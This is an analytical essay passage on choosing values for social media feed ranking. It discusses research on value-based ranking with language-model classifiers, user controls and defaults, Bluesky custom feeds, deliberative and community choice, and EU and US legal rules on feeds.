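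The scoring rule in the X experiment has a related weakness, because it could push down a post that defends democracy and leave in place one that attacks it. A furious post accusing the other party of trying to overturn an election could express dislike of the party, distrust of people, unwillingness to befriend its voters and opposition to working with it. Those are four of the eight attitudes, so the extension would push the post down. A calm post proposing that a governor ignore a court ruling might express only one or two, and would stay where it was.

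Piccardi and colleagues did not report how often such cases arise, and many hostile posts are probably plain abuse. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger "may be appropriate in the face of injustice" and say that a feed should balance several values. But their own studies tested only the hostility score, not a feed that balanced it with other values.

Treating both parties the same can also mean either applying one rule to everyone or demoting equal numbers of posts from each party. In the first of the mock-feed studies, Republicans scored 20.5 out of 100 on support for undemocratic practices and Democrats scored 12.7. Both averages are low and come from a single online sample. But if posts showed a similar difference, applying one rule would demote more Republican posts, and demoting equal numbers would require more leniency toward Republicans. The eight-attitude score applies one rule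 to everyone. Add News starts from a different kind of balance, with equal shares for left and right.

Even a balanced design can affect groups differently. The X experiment found no significant difference between the parties, but in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, news knowledge fell by 0.15 SD among participants who were not Democrats. This is one of many subgroup results and may be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is a serious harm that doesn't show up in the average.

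About half of the Challenge's reduction in polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The index counts this as an improvement whether a person began to judge their party more fairly or lost interest in a cause worth fighting for.

Researchers also disagree about whether reducing hostility protects democracy. Stray and colleagues cite studies that link affective polarization to weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge others that find limited evidence of a link, including a 2023 paper by Broockman, Kalla and Westwood. The ranking experiments give the sceptics some support. In the mock feed, hostility fell by five degrees while support for undemocratic practices stayed the same, and in the Challenge, support for partisan violence did not fall. Jia and colleagues reply that such support is harder to change in a short time, but the Challenge lasted six months.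 A platform that wants to protect elections would do better to measure support for elections directly.

Stray and colleagues write that their goal is "to transform conflict from destructive to constructive forms", without eliminating it or enforcing consensus. This is their answer to the charge that they want to suppress conflict, and it draws on conflict resolution and on agonistic theories like Mouffe's. The goal is reasonable, and it leaves room for angry campaigns.

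Their main measure fits the goal only loosely, though. Mouffe's adversaries may dislike each other intensely, provided they accept each other's right to speak and to win. Someone who rates the other party at 10 degrees but would defend its right to govern after an election has already made the change that matters to Mouffe, yet she scores worse on the thermometer than someone who rates it at 50 and would let her own party ignore the result. Questions about such rights would test the goal better, as would an analysis of whether participants who argued with opponents began to answer their points. The team could attempt that analysis with the posts and comments it has already collected.

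## Who should choose the values: each user, a community or the law?

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers decided that a post should gain points for compassion and lose them for moral outrage, and the participants had no say. A platform could instead let each reader set the weights, so that two people who value frankness and courtesy differently would get different feeds. Several research systems now do this fairly well. But most people never use the controls they already have, and a feed also affects people who don't read it.

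### A library of 78 values

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, present a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by values she picks from a library. They started with 145 values from six published frameworks. Three come from psychology and the study of cultures, such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and three from research on online platforms, such as the list of values for recommender systems by Stray and colleagues. The team turned these into a working library in three steps:

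1. Two researchers removed values that software could not find in a single post or that depend heavily on personal taste. Compassion can appear in a post, for example, but control over one's recommender is a feature of a platform. This left 111 values.
2. The team rewrote the definitions as instructions for a language model, which judges whether each value is absent from a post (0), weakly present (1) or strongly present (2).
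3. They ran the model on posts from the feeds of 100 X users and merged values that tended to appear together, with a correlation of at least 0.6. This left 78 values.

The user gives each value she cares about a weight between −1 and 1. The extension collects about 70 posts from her For You feed and ranks them by the weighted sum of their labels. The table applies this ranking to the toy feed of three posts, with invented labels. Reader 1 sets knowledge at 1, cheerfulness at 0.5 and offensiveness at −0.5. Reader 2 sets them at 0.25, 1 and −0.5.

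| Post | Knowledge | Cheerfulness | Offensiveness | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, angry testimony | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| B, pet photo | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C, calm unpopular case | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Reader 1 sees the unpopular argument first, and Reader 2 sees the pet photo first. Each reader set the relative weight of knowledge and cheerfulness and can change it.

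Kolluri and colleagues checked the model's ratings for 12 of the values against human ratings, with five raters per post. The model was right 81.2% of the time about whether a value was present, and its ratings were closer to the average rating than a typical human rater's were. But that average hides disagreement among raters. Users choose how much weight each value gets, but they don't choose how it is defined. A user who raises the weight on "equality" gets posts that express equality as an average rater understands it, which may not be what she means by it.

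In interviews with 12 people who tried the extension, 10 preferred the full library to a single framework. Some had not thought of their feeds in terms of values before. One noticed "obedient" on the list, thought of videos by "trad wives" (women who promote traditional housewifery) and decided against them.

A larger experiment gave 257 people ten minutes to adjust their feeds using either the full library or one of the six frameworks. People agreed on a good deal, and in both conditions they raised the weights on wisdom, accuracy and compassion on average and lowered the weight on spam. Nearly a third of those with the full library set a weight even on its least popular value, although being paid to try the sliders may have encouraged them.

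People who had only one framework gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group could express themselves more precisely, through values such as tolerance and compassion. That is plausible, but it also means that whoever decides which values people can choose from affects how much equality counts.

The menu leaves out every value that describes a whole list of posts rather than a single post. The team dropped "diversity of content" in the first step for this reason. A reader who wants to hear several sides of a debate can give "broadminded" more weight, but she may get ten broadminded posts that make the same argument. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people might amplify only the values that fit their ideology.

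### Can people recognise the feed they asked for?

A long list of values also makes the conflicts between them harder to see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 values, which Epstein and colleagues also used to study X's feed. Schwartz arranges these values in a circle, where neighbours, such as caring and concern for equality, share a motive, and values on opposite sides, such as caring and personal achievement, tend to conflict.

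The method resembles Alexandria's, except that the language model scores each value from 0 to 6. The researchers then tested whether people could tell the resulting ranking from X's own. Participants saw two unlabelled versions of their feed side by side and had to say which one followed the chosen values, so someone guessing would be right half the time.

| What determined the ranking | Correct answers |
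|---|---|
| One value that a questionnaire showed was important to the participant | 76.1% |
| One value that the participant set with a slider | 72.6% |
| Two or more values that the participant set with sliders | 61.5% |

The first row comes from an experiment with 141 people and the other two from one with 250. Assuming that people who could not tell the feeds apart guessed, participants really recognised their feed about 45% of the time after moving one slider, but only 23% of the time after moving several. The rate did not fall significantly further as people moved more sliders. The share of correct answers also varied by value. It was 90% when the feed promoted caring, but only 47% when it promoted not upsetting other people.

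This is a practical problem for pluralism because a person with plural values will move several sliders. If she can't tell whether the feed follows her settings, she will struggle to correct them or to notice that a platform is ignoring them.

When participants could move all 19 sliders, their settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their personal values. The rank correlation between their new feeds and X's was only 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that X's ranking does not reflect what users want. But a random shuffle would also give a correlation near zero, so the figure shows only that the sliders changed the feed a lot. Each participant used the system for one session, and nobody knows whether people would keep using such a feed for a month.

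Sliders also cannot express conditions. Someone may want posts about security and caring only when the subject is politics, and no set of 19 weights can represent that preference.

### Asking for a feed in words

Ordinary language can express such conditions, but people often leave out what matters to them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that interviews people about the feed they want. The study used Bluesky, a social network where anyone can build a feed for others to use. The model asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then what makes a post useful or annoying. One participant wanted to know what was happening in "my community". The model asked which area that meant, and the participant answered north-east Ohio. This clarification led to a feed with more local news and fewer irrelevant weather alerts.

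In the experiment, 400 people first described a feed without help. Some of them then did the interview, while the others got written advice and revised their descriptions by hand. Everyone compared the new feed with the one from their original description.

| Method | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

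The interview helped modestly. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in the new feeds, compared with 50% in the originals. They also rated the posts in their original feeds lower than the other group did, perhaps because the questions had raised their standards.

Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people partly construct their preferences during the interview. This need not be a fault, since a conversation with a thoughtful friend has the same effect. But a platform that owns the interviewer can decide which suggestions to make, much as it now decides which survey question to ask.

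Some people who preferred their original feed called the new one "extremely repetitive". The system rates posts one at a time, so it could not carry out a request for balance. Alexandria had to leave out diversity for the same reason.

### What people do with real controls

The participants in these studies were paid to adjust their feeds. According to a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few percent of users on most platforms touch the controls that affect ranking, apart from following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had left the algorithmic feed. Platformer, a technology newsletter, describes an employee's finding that 0.165% of teenagers turned on an Instagram prompt to take a break after long scrolling. His manager reportedly told him not to worry, since "the team exists partially to protect the company" against lawsuits.

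An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, shows how much defaults affect users' settings. When people had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. The two figures would be about the same if settings simply expressed what people want, so the default seems to have determined the setting for roughly a third of users.

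Low use of a control is poor evidence that people are content with their feed or want the setting they leave unchanged. Even when a platform lets users choose the values, it still chooses for almost everybody by setting the default.

Better design can get more people to use controls. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by introducing controls to new users, prompting people to use them or making them easier to find. Meta has also been making its controls simpler. Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users the topics it has inferred from their activity and lets them change the list. Hutchinson reported in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026) that the feature reached the main feed in June 2026. In October, Facebook began to accept requests in plain language and to ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post as interesting or not, according to Hutchinson's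 *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026).

More people may use a control that takes one typed sentence than one with nineteen sliders. But these tools mainly cover topics and interests. When a user asks for gardening instead of football, the weights Meta sets still determine how angry a gardening post may be and whether she sees both sides of an argument about pesticides.

Few people use controls, but their feedback can improve other people's feeds. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the cross in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. Survey scores rose by 3.3% for "worth your time" and by 4.3% for useful political discussions, and inflammatory viral posts became 8% to 10% less common.

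A control that changes other people's feeds works like a vote, though, and some people use it strategically. A 2019 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that Twitter users reported and hid posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms have responded by capping the influence of such signals, and some have explored scoring each user's trustworthiness. Both measures let the platform decide how much each user's vote counts.

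### Choosing among other people's feeds

A reader who doesn't want to set weights could pick a feed whose maker shares her values. Bluesky has roughly 40,000 such feeds by 18,000 creators. Wang and Singhal (2026) tested how evenly these feeds treat authors in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*. They recorded the top 50 posts of 1,366 feeds about every ten minutes between February and April 2026, then looked for cases where different authors posted identical text within two hours of each other.

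Across 250 feeds, there were 64,853 sets of identical posts. In 33% of the sets, the feed showed one copy while another was missing from the list. In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten and another was missing. Wording cannot explain the gap, because it was the same in each copy.

The author's history on the feed explained some of the difference in ranking. Wang and Singhal compared 6,768 pairs of copies in which the feed had shown one author before but not the other. The newcomer's copy ranked higher in only 16% of pairs. Even when the newcomer had more followers than the other author, the newcomer's copy ranked lower 74% of the time.

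Most of the duplicates were headlines, fan hashtags and greetings, so the result may not hold for original arguments. The researchers also could not see how most of the feeds work. Some may accept posts only from a fixed list of accounts, which would be a sensible rule for a feed of posts by working scientists. Still, the study shows that having thousands of independent feeds does not ensure that any of them will show a newcomer's posts. Readers can leave a feed they dislike, but authors have no similar remedy when a feed omits their posts.

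### How one person's feed affects others

Suppose 1,000 readers each have room for one more post, and two equally good posts compete for the place, one by a familiar author and one by a newcomer. If software breaks the tie at random, each author gets about 500 readers. If every reader's settings give familiar authors a 1% bonus, the newcomer gets none. Each reader's slight preference is reasonable, and none of them decided that newcomers should have no audience.

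Other citizens have an interest too, because people vote and act on what they have read. Popowski and colleagues worry that some people will use custom feeds to avoid news or to surround themselves with misinformation. A feed that perfectly matches its maker's values can also harm others more directly. They describe how anyone on Bluesky can publish a feed that gathers posts from small accounts and points hostile strangers towards them.

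Central control also has failures. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some people wanted to avoid misinformation entirely, while others wanted to see what their relatives were reading so they could discuss it with them. No single rule suits both groups. Personal settings also protect people whose needs differ from the majority's, such as someone who finds an ordinary subject distressing.

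The case for letting each user choose is strongest where the choice mainly affects that user, as with humour, topics or the amount of bad news they see. It is much weaker where the choice affects other people, such as whether a stranger's abuse reaches its target or a new author finds an audience. It is weaker still for ranking the comments under a post, because everyone usually sees them in the same order.

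### Deciding together

One way to make a joint decision is to learn each group's trade-offs and let the groups vote. 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh food charity that Stray praises, did this with a Borda count. This method has a defect that Arrow's theorem leads one to expect, which is that adding or removing one option can change how the others rank. The groups' votes also had to be weighted, so the researchers asked the participants to choose the weights. They gave the charity's staff the largest share and donors the smallest.

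The same method would work for the toy feed. Suppose three groups want the toxicity penalty *w* at 0, 0.5 and 1. They would rank the posts A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A, respectively. If first place earns two points and second place one, the pet photo (B) gets five points, the angry testimony (A) three and the calm argument for an unpopular view (C) one. The vote is fair to the three groups, but it could only choose among penalties for toxicity. If the groups also care about new ideas, they need a way to add a measure of novelty before they vote.

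Deliberative forums let people discuss such questions before they answer. In December 2022 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened about 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The participants read briefing material, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. Meta chose the subject, and the participants' conclusions were only advice. Unlike sliders or the simulated juries of Gordon and colleagues, a forum allows people to hear reasons and change their minds. It is too slow to set hundreds of weights, but it could decide whether newcomers should have reserved places in a feed.

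A community can also define the measures themselves. Wikipedia's volunteers did so for ORES, a scoring service that the Wikimedia Foundation introduced in 2015 to help editors find edits that needed checking. Volunteers in various language editions labelled past edits, and ORES learned to predict separately whether an edit damaged the article and whether its author had meant well. Editors could therefore treat a beginner's clumsy mistake differently from vandalism, whereas a single quality score would have merged the two.

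Choosing values as a community is easier for Wikipedia than for a social network, because Wikipedia's editors share a purpose. Even a small community has to decide who speaks for it. In a survey of members of more than 2,000 Reddit communities, moderators wanted their communities to be much less democratic than other members did. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a "marketplace of values" in which communities publish definitions and other people subscribe to them. They leave open whether a committee should review the definitions or anyone should be free to add one.

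Public-service media hand the decision to professionals with a public mandate. At Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, editors rate news items for importance, how long they will stay relevant and how well they serve the station's public mission. Software then uses the ratings to order the items in the app. A listener who disagrees can complain about an editor's judgement more easily than about a prediction learned from clicks. However, editors can rate a few hundred stories a day, but not the millions of posts on a social network.

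Some rules for broadcasters apply to a whole catalogue. EU law requires on-demand video services, public and commercial, to reserve at least 30% of their catalogues for European works and to give those works prominence. A quota can protect variety even when each item it protects would score lower than its competitors. This quota is crude, since a film's country of origin is a poor guide to its point of view, and a quota for political opinions would require someone to classify them.

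### What the law requires of feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act contains the broadest legal duties on ranking. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must explain the main factors their recommenders use and any options users have to change those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use personal data to predict users' interests (profiling). They must assess at least once a year whether their systems create risks to free expression, elections, children or mental health, among other things, and take steps to reduce any risks they find.

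A feed without profiling need not be chronological. A platform could show everyone the day's most-liked posts and still comply, so the rule limits the use of personal data but does not prevent ranking for engagement. The option can also be hard to find or keep. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make its feeds without profiling easier to reach and to stop its apps from switching users back to profiled ones.

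Australia's proposed right to a chronological feed is more specific. US teenagers are getting a similar option through a court settlement. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had failed to protect young users. From December, Instagram users aged 13 to 17 can choose a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (2026). Parents who supervise an account can make this feed the default, but teenagers can still open the algorithmic one. The California Attorney General describes the option as a feed that does not use an algorithm to target teenagers.

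EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that teenagers have to opt in and that Meta can go on using behavioural data to hold their attention. The like-count figures give this objection considerable weight. By contrast, Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). If the default matters as much for feeds as it did for like counts, the settlement will hide like counts from most teenagers but have much less effect on which posts they see.

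The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's data, systems and staff. The auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general, with public summaries. Most of the settlement's duties last ten years. JURIST notes that only the courts and the participating governments can enforce them, so a teenager whose feed breaks the rules gains no new right to sue.

### Choosing values or removing a proxy

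A right to a chronological feed lets users remove predicted engagement from their ranking, but it doesn't define what a feed should be for. It replaces predicted engagement with recency, which favours accounts that post often. An account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times as many places in the feed as one that posts once, whatever readers think of either. The option benefits people who dislike having their behaviour predicted, but an unpopular argument by someone who posts rarely may be no more visible than before.

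The EU's duty to assess risks comes closer to choosing values, because it names several and requires platforms to protect them all, but it does not set their relative weights. For example, demoting angry political posts before an election may protect the vote but restrict expression. The company first decides how to weigh the two, and the regulator can challenge its decision. This is a fairly sensible arrangement for a pluralist, provided that the company has to state its reasons publicly.

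There are good reasons for the law to stop short of setting weights. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use value-based ranking to impose its values on a population. A ministry that could raise "tradition" or "obedience" in everyone's feed would have a power that few democracies give to censors. Readers would hardly notice, since people in the researchers' experiments often failed to recognise a feed they had designed themselves.

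The law could instead set limits on results. *Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) proposes that platforms run randomised trials, as part of ordinary product development, to measure how product changes affect the health of whole populations. Companies could pursue whatever they liked until a trial showed meaningful harm. Lubin and Gilbert would start with mental health and social trust, because people of different politics already agree that these matter.

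This proposal does choose a few values, but it treats them as constraints instead of adding them to a sum. Its weak point is measurement. Most ranking changes affect wellbeing so little that a hundred could each pass while together causing serious harm. Regulators would need to test each change and also compare the current feed with one from several years earlier. Social trust has the same problem as the feeling thermometer, since people sometimes lose trust in an institution because they have learned the truth about it.

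A platform could also limit users' own settings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a platform might let people change how common a value is in their feed only within a range taken from the whole population, so that nobody could mute a competing value completely. If posts about tolerance made up between 4% and 15% of most people's feeds, a user could reduce them to 4% but no lower.

If the platform calculates that range from current feeds, the range will move as people change their settings. If all users lower their tolerance to 4%, 4% becomes normal, and they can go lower after the next calculation. A fixed minimum would prevent this, but a legislature, a citizens' forum or the company would have to choose the number and defend it to people who wanted a lower one.
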